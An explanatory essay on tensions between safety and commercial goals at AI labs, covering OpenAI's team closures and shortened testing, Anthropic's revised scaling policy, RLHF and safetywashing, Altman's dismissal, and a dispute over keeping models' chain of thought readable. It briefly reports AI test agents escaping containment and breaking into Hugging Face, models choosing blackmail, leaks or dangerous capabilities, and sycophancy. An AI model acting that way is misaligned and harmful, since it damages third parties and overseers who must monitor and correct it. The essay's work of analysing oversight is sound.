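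Kahn's sources also disagreed about when the shortage of computers began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then, after Altman's return, stopped working at the company. They thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it computers. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a personal rift between Altman and Sutskever was part of the cause. The sixth source's account would mean that OpenAI's priorities were against the team even while Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was leading it, which is closer to what Leike alleged.

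All six spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, hadn't known about it and had never used it. The clause probably still kept some people quiet, so more staff may have had complaints than said so publicly at the time.

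Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach to safety. They wanted rigorous tests of the models under development and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and put less weight on theoretical work about controlling much more powerful models. The disagreement was partly about technique, and a reasonable person could agree with Altman and Brockman. But their approach also moved safety work towards the models that OpenAI was about to sell.

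### Closed teams and absorbed work

After Leike left, OpenAI told the Superalignment team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had folded their work into its wider research arm so that they would no longer be isolated.

Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can notice problems early and are more likely to see colleagues use their methods, which is a good reason to place them there. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, however, those who used to work only on safety may now put less effort into it. Their manager has a model to finish, so they have to divide their time between that task, which is easy to measure, and safety, which is very hard to measure.

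In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and OpenAI moved the other members to different teams. He wrote that OpenAI, other frontier labs and the world were not ready, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He wanted more freedom to publish and expected to have more influence from outside. His departure is better evidence that labs are unprepared than that executives overruled him.

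A third closure followed in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". The article's author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Despite its name, the team didn't do alignment research, so its closure is weaker evidence about catastrophe prevention than the closure of Superalignment.

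Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's reply that the work continued in other teams by looking at where former members went and whether they still publish safety research. The early signs were poor. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) relayed a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left the company by August 2024, though OpenAI may have hired others to replace them. At Anthropic, too, Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

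"The OpenAI Files", a report by two nonprofit watchdogs critical of the company, collects many of these episodes from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Fortune, 2025). It is useful for finding evidence, but much of it retells the same events, and the same few former employees appear in several accounts. Multiple articles about the Superalignment team's computing resources, for example, are evidence about only one decision.

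### Shorter tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week so that it could launch the model in May. Unnamed employees said the company had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and one thought OpenAI had basically failed at its own process. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

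In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a model built to reason at length before answering. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers also worried that they were examining earlier versions of models rather than the ones customers would get. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and its head of safety systems said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

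Calendar time alone is a poor measure of testing. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight that would take people weeks. Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic moved from a full round of tests every three months to one every six, because the shorter interval had led staff to favor frequent tests over comprehensive ones. The change appears in the history attached to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

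Some tests can't go faster, though. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk from biological weapons is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high either. Measuring the risk requires watching people attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and by the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model. Automating the quick tests, as OpenAI did, doesn't determine how high the risk is.

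The evidence for automation is better in attempts to break a model's safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with reward programmes that ran between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, and the goal covered only one kind of filter, but the result still supports the idea that machines can quickly do what used to take hundreds of people.

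Much less has been reported about how long tests took in 2026 than in the two years before. Anthropic's policy calls for a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but it doesn't set a minimum testing period before release. In November the company introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei says outside evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at the company. They could check whether it keeps to the 14 days. They could also publish how long staff had with the final version of a model and which tests they didn't finish, information outsiders have mostly had to learn from leaks.

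### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The cases so far mostly concern OpenAI, whose critics often held up Anthropic as the alternative. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked levels of precautions, called AI Safety Levels, to dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would need stronger filters and better protection against theft. Anthropic said, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

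Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic kept a list of things it would do whatever its competitors did, and moved more demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place but had weakened its promises about the future. For example, protection of its models against theft by foreign states moved from a commitment to a recommendation.

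In return, Anthropic promised to publish the regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It wrote that it needed the goals because such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Few companies describe the conflict so openly in an official policy.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It argued that if one lab stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, as the biological tests showed, and the government action it had hoped for hadn't come. Finally, it doubted that any single company could meet the highest standards. It cited a report in which the research organisation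 RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also argue that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to take very expensive measures or pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Removing that incentive might make its reports more honest. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

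They also point out that the promise always had an exception. In the first version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency involving a reckless rival. The second version widened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them.

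Whether commercial goals won here depends partly on what counts as winning. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals moved ahead, hadn't yet arisen, so there is no sign that it overruled researchers who wanted to stop a particular model. But it did remove a rule that researchers could have cited in a future dispute, and without that rule they have to persuade executives when stopping would cost the company the most.

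Anthropic's main reason is also hard to separate from its business interests, because a company that wants to prevent catastrophe by staying at the frontier would avoid pausing while rivals catch up, and so would a company that only wants to make money. Outsiders can learn which motive is stronger only when the two lead to different decisions.

The new policy does describe such a case. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. The condition for a delay may therefore rarely hold,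 and Anthropic would itself judge whether it did.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances too, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to pause. In the history attached to the later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company described this addition as mostly a clarification.

### Would stopping alone achieve anything?

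An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. If a leading lab stopped, outsiders could partly test this claim by seeing whether its rivals kept to their schedules, which would support it, or slowed down too, which would weaken it. Nobody can directly check the further claim that the world would be less safe with a careful lab in second place, because that would require knowing how the same years would have gone with a different leader.

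Even if rivals wouldn't slow down, a pause might do some good, because it would keep one dangerous model out of the world for a while. Williams and Freund argue that it would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A company that reports a high risk but releases the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

Anthropic has since shown that it will accept some delay on its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei maintains that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable,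 but says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

The six-week delay is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety always loses, but it is much less than Anthropic promised in 2023. The company chose this delay itself and knew roughly what it would cost. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop training until its safeguards were ready, however long that took.

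## The view that safety and business strengthen each other

On both views so far, safety work delays a lab or reduces its sales. Anthropic's leaders argue that it can also attract customers and staff, and that a careful lab with enough of both can lead its competitors to raise their standards. They call this a "race to the top".

### The race to the top

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Such models are expensive, and each generation costs more than the last. In a hypothetical example from Amodei, reported by The Decoder, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 brings in $200 million in 2024, but the company still loses $800 million that year because it spends $1 billion on the next model.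 A safety-minded lab that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep increasing its sales or keep finding investors who expect them to grow.

Sales are also supposed to give the lab influence. If a careful lab does as well as careless ones, its competitors can't claim that precautions would ruin them. Regulators can cite the lab as proof that a rule is workable, and customers and job applicants can ask other labs for the same standards.

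Anthropic admitted in the same essay that safety-motivated research could speed the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back avoided adding to the race, but an unreleased model also puts little pressure on competitors.

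OpenAI and Google now have safety frameworks too, which Anthropic's supporters can count as a success. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused them, since all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. Labs can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The institute probably grades strictly, but its finding that companies loosened their commitments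 is hard to reconcile with a race to the top.

### What customers pay for

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). In another interview, she said that companies in regulated industries want a reliable model and a responsible long-term partner, not just the smartest model (Briefly's *Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei says trusted enterprise AI will transcend the hype*). Her brother Dario made the same point to Fortune (2025): "Businesses value trust and reliability."

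The Amodeis are describing their own product, but some journalists agree with them. Kahn (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue fits that claim, but a better model for office work could also explain the growth. Better evidence would come from customers who chose between models of similar quality and price.

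One episode comes closer to separating the effect of reputation from that of product quality. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an unsigned summary of Axios' reporting, says that Anthropic surged to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. A sudden improvement in the product probably doesn't explain the rise. But the refusal brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and people who download an app haven't necessarily paid for it. They were also responding to a public stand on military use, which is much easier to see than careful testing.

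Talking about danger may even put customers off. Fortune (2026) compared Amodei with the airlines, which learned not to advertise themselves as safe because the word made passengers think about crashes. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told the magazine that the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, which killed 270 people, finally convinced the whole industry to drop the word. The comparison is limited because airlines could stay quiet about safety when regulators required it of all of them, while the United States had no federal rules on AI safety in late 2025.

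Even customers who care about safety can reward only what they can see. A bank will notice if a model invents figures or leaks a client's records. It probably won't notice whether the same model would help a stranger make a weapon, and most of the harm from such a weapon would fall on other people. Competition for the bank's business therefore gives a lab good reason to make its model reliable, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes.

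Customers might learn more about a model's safety from published scores, but the scores can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 models on three safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The tests ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. It came last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, in which models review records of what agents did. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to finish the task. On R-Judge's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

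### Recruiting and keeping researchers

An unnamed OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). The remark is somewhat credible because an investor has no obvious reason to flatter safety researchers. It also makes economic sense, because the best researchers are very scarce and those with offers as large as Meta's in 2025 can afford to choose an employer for its values.

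Some researchers have chosen a lab for its reputation on safety, or at least said they have. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after criticising OpenAI's priorities. But Meta's offers attracted leading researchers, so a reputation for preventing catastrophe is not the only way to recruit.

A lab that recruits people by promising caution also has to satisfy them after they join. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. These cases are too few to measure how much a safety reputation helps with hiring. Labs could measure this from their own records by counting how often candidates turn down better-paid offers from less careful competitors.

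### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of research that served both safety and business. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Reinforcement learning needs a rule for giving rewards, but nobody can write an exact formula for many of the things people want, such as a clean table. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may earn a high reward without doing what its makers intended. The researchers wanted to solve this problem, which they linked to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

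Human judgement replaced the formula. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The system then trained to earn a high predicted reward, and people compared new clips to keep improving the reward model.

The reward model estimates the chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B from the total rewards it predicts for them, R_A and R_B:

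P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the two totals are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and to 88% if A leads by 2. When people keep choosing a clip that the reward model rated lower, training adjusts the model's predictions to fit their choices.

The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

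Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team turned the method into a way to improve a product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of a text and often didn't do what users asked. Leike was one of the team's leaders. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

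1. The contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned from these rankings, using about 33,000 requests.
3. The team trained the model by reinforcement learning to give answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 requests.

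OpenAI trained GPT-3 further, using imitation and reinforcement learning, and called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The further training for the large version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

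Some of the improvements also made the model safer. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the text it had received, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But it wasn't less biased, and when users asked for toxic text it produced far more than GPT-3 did. Training a model to be more obedient makes it more useful to criminals as well as customers, and Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

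The training also made InstructGPT worse on some standard tests of language ability. The team called this decline an "alignment tax" and reversed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They warned that labs might not adopt a safety technique with a high tax. Their own technique had a low tax and improved the product immediately, which made it easy for labs to adopt.

OpenAI used the same approach, learning from human feedback, for ChatGPT. Anthropic built on it with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, reducing the need for human ratings. Anthropic says that neither this work nor its automated searches for flaws in models would have been possible without the original method, which it insists "really" was safety research.

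That fairly describes where the method came from and how researchers later used it. But ChatGPT's success also brought money and competitors into the field. The method reduced the overall risk of catastrophe only if the better safety tools outweigh the faster race, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

### Capability work under another name

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that much of what labs call safety progress is just progress in general ability. They call presenting it as safety progress "safetywashing". If they are right, safety and business strengthen each other less than they appear to, because some of the apparent overlap comes from counting the same improvement in ability as progress on both.

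They tested this on dozens of models. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one ability score, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly, 0 that they were unrelated, and a negative number that more capable models tended to do worse on safety tests. Ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

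| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
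| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinions | −0.67 |

A lab could improve its results on the first four tests by training a bigger model, but that would probably worsen its results on the last two. Human feedback can't be the only cause of the sycophancy, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same pattern in models that hadn't yet had any chat training. Feedback may contribute, though, since people may reward answers that agree with them.

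The critique applies only partly to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size and design, with and without the new training, so size can't explain why InstructGPT made up less information. However, they trained it mostly to satisfy contractors who judged its answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. Ren and colleagues relay the objection that this kind of alignment is "business alignment", which teaches a model to do office tasks well but has little to do with wider human values. The high correlation for MT-Bench partly supports that objection.

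Later studies suggest that more capable models aren't automatically safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) examined how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and users' ratings. Claude 4 Sonnet turned to dangerous capabilities much less readily than most of the models that users rated above it. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were better at customer-service tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They had only about 20 models for each comparison, so the numbers are rough.

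*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concluded that training aimed specifically at safety had made agents much less vulnerable than general progress alone would have. This counts against the charge that safety research is only capability research. But it also complicates the view that safety and business strengthen each other, because customers who pay for smarter models won't automatically get safer ones; the lab has to do additional work that someone is willing to pay for.

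### Does disagreement improve decisions?

Another argument for keeping both goals in one company is that people who disagree may share more of what they know. Psychologists study this with a puzzle called a hidden profile. They give each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, chosen so that the best option looks poor until the members pool them.

Groups are bad at pooling what their members know. In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups made the best choice when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when members had to pool them. Disagreement didn't help, contrary to what Stasser and Titus expected. Of the groups that began in disagreement, 12% made the best choice, compared with 24% of those that began in agreement.

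Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tried again with 135 groups of three German students. Each group had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But most students saw only six facts about each candidate, so the best candidate seemed to have three good points and three bad ones, and the others four good and two bad. The students each chose a favourite alone, and the researchers then grouped them according to their choices.

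| Situation before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The increase from 7% to 26% is the interesting result because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes, compared with 54% and 15 minutes for groups that agreed. But the increase was barely statistically significant, and the 1985 study found no benefit. The 62% is also hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't form those groups entirely at random, and a student who picked the best candidate from misleading facts may have been unusually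 good at the task.

A lab resembles these groups in that its information is scattered. Testers know what a model did when they attacked it, product staff know how customers use it, and the executive who approves the release may have seen neither. But the students all wanted to find the best pilot and could win a music voucher if they succeeded. They had no bosses or careers to worry about and no reason to hide facts. In a lab, a dispute over goals can continue after everyone has shared what they know, and either side may prefer to withhold some facts.

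The experiment is therefore better evidence for hiring people who judge the same question differently than for hiring people with different goals. A lab might get part of the benefit without real disagreement, since reviews cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups also decide better when someone has the job of arguing against the favoured option.

### When a precaution costs a release

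Learning from human feedback was an easy case because it was cheap and customers liked the result immediately. A lab that delays a model for months to finish testing it for biological risks gets no comparable benefit. Its customers may never know what the tests prevented, and some may switch to a competitor while they wait.

A defender of the harmony view can answer that a serious accident would cost the lab far more than a delay. That is true of accidents that customers would trace to the lab, and it gives even a purely commercial company some reason to be careful. But executives have to weigh a sale they will certainly lose this quarter if they delay against an accident that may never happen, and an existential catastrophe would leave no customers to punish them.

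The labs' published rules are supposed to protect precautions in such cases, but the labs interpret those rules themselves. When critics said that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework required, the company replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

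Amodei himself admitted in Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) that Anthropic finds it difficult to balance safety with commercial pressure.

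## When researchers and executives disagree, who decides

Executives settle most disputes inside a lab because they control its budgets and release dates. A researcher who thinks the executives are making a dangerous mistake can appeal to someone with power over them, or try to give them more to lose by going ahead. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried both.

### Formal levers

A lab's board has the most power because it can dismiss the chief executive. But directors learn about the company mainly from the executives they supervise, and ordinary researchers rarely get to speak to the board. Boards can also delegate their authority to a committee. In September 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

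Staff who can't reach a director can cite the lab's safety framework, although executives decide how to interpret it. Outside evaluators can't stop a release, but they can publish their findings if their agreement with the lab allows it.

Some employees also have legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. The act doesn't protect staff who talk to journalists or outside researchers, though much of the dissent of 2026 became public that way. Anthropic's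 employees gained further protection when its shares began trading, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

### Informal levers

Top researchers can bargain because labs struggle to replace them. According to Curi, labs also let some of them comment freely on X about the AI race and give them favorable terms for receiving their shares. A researcher who already owns most of their shares gives up less by leaving.

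A threat to quit works only if executives believe it and the loss would be large. Suppose delaying a model would cost a lab $300 million, and ten researchers say they will leave unless the lab delays it. If losing each one would cost $50 million and executives think there is a 30% chance they mean it, the expected loss is 10 × $50 million × 0.3, or $150 million, so the lab releases the model. With thirty researchers, the expected loss is $450 million, so the lab waits. Open letters and group chats matter partly because they let thirty people find one another before any of them takes a risk alone.

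Researchers who carry out a threat to resign can weaken their own cause. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, and that those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so the complaints lose their best advocates. A safety researcher who quits may get a week of publicity but will no longer be in the meetings about the next model.

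Job applicants have some influence too. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts recruits.

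A leak can reach everyone at once, including directors and legislators. It also gives executives a reason to share less with their own staff, which can leave other researchers without the information they need to object.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave almost no details. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

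Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Altman was back within five days, and D'Angelo was the only director who had voted against him and kept his seat.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the previous board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Many outsiders had at first thought the board acted because OpenAI was moving too fast. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions.

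The evidence about candour is stronger. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He also admitted that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had relied heavily on other people's accounts.

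On a TED podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, answered by citing WilmerHale's findings.

Her last accusation makes safety and candour hard to separate. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told Murati the legal department saw no need for a safety board to review the GPT-4 Turbo model. According to Hagey, the company's top lawyer denied to Murati that he had said this. If that is right, a director who had no objection to OpenAI's speed could still have concluded that the board couldn't supervise its safety.

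A struggle for control also preceded the dismissal. That October Toner published a paper comparing Anthropic's caution favorably with OpenAI's conduct, and Altman wanted her off the board. She says he misled other directors to force her out. Sutskever testified that he had waited to act until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The three explanations fit together reasonably well into one account, in which directors who cared about the mission stopped believing the chief executive and each side then tried to remove the other.

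Staff pressure decided the outcome, but it favored the chief executive over directors who were worried about oversight. Many signers admired Altman, the board had given them no evidence against him, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave unusually credible, because they could go together and keep their colleagues and careers. Safety researchers who want a lab to slow down seldom have an offer like that, since a rival that hires them is probably trying to build the same thing.

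### A proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

Nearly three years later, safety researchers at OpenAI tried to get the company's leaders to change its plans. The dispute began over reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers can read this writing, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Another design might let models do more of this reasoning without writing it down.

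In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were all working at OpenAI by the summer of 2026, when staff at some AI companies discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the three researchers responded.

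Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI gave him permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets before sending it.

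They wanted an agreement between companies because a lab that kept its models readable on its own might lose out. Suppose two labs can each switch to an opaque design. A lab that switches alone gains a commercial lead worth 4, and its rival loses 4. If both switch, neither gains a lead. Each lab also counts the loss of readable reasoning as a harm of 3 for every lab that switches, including itself.

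| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stays readable | 0 | −7 |
| Lab switches | 1 | −6 |

The lab does better by switching away from readable reasoning whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't switch, and −6 instead of −7 if the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both switch and end up with −6, when they could have had 0. But if a lab valued the loss of readability at 5 instead of 3, it would keep its own reasoning readable even if its rival switched. The choice therefore depends on how much a lab's leaders value being able to read what a model is thinking.

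### Hugging Face and the dispute over METR's access

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hundreds of agents had worked together. The incident showed the practical value of the chain of thought, the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI's researchers read to find out what had happened.

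OpenAI also agreed to let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, investigate the incident. Staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the records.

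Both sides had a reasonable case. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an evaluator who learns it could reveal it by accident. But if a lab under investigation chooses what the investigators can read, nobody outside the lab can rule out that it withheld something important.

### OpenAI fires three researchers

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too was concerned about a race towards models that people can't monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security team asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them about a week later. The firings were public by 1 October.

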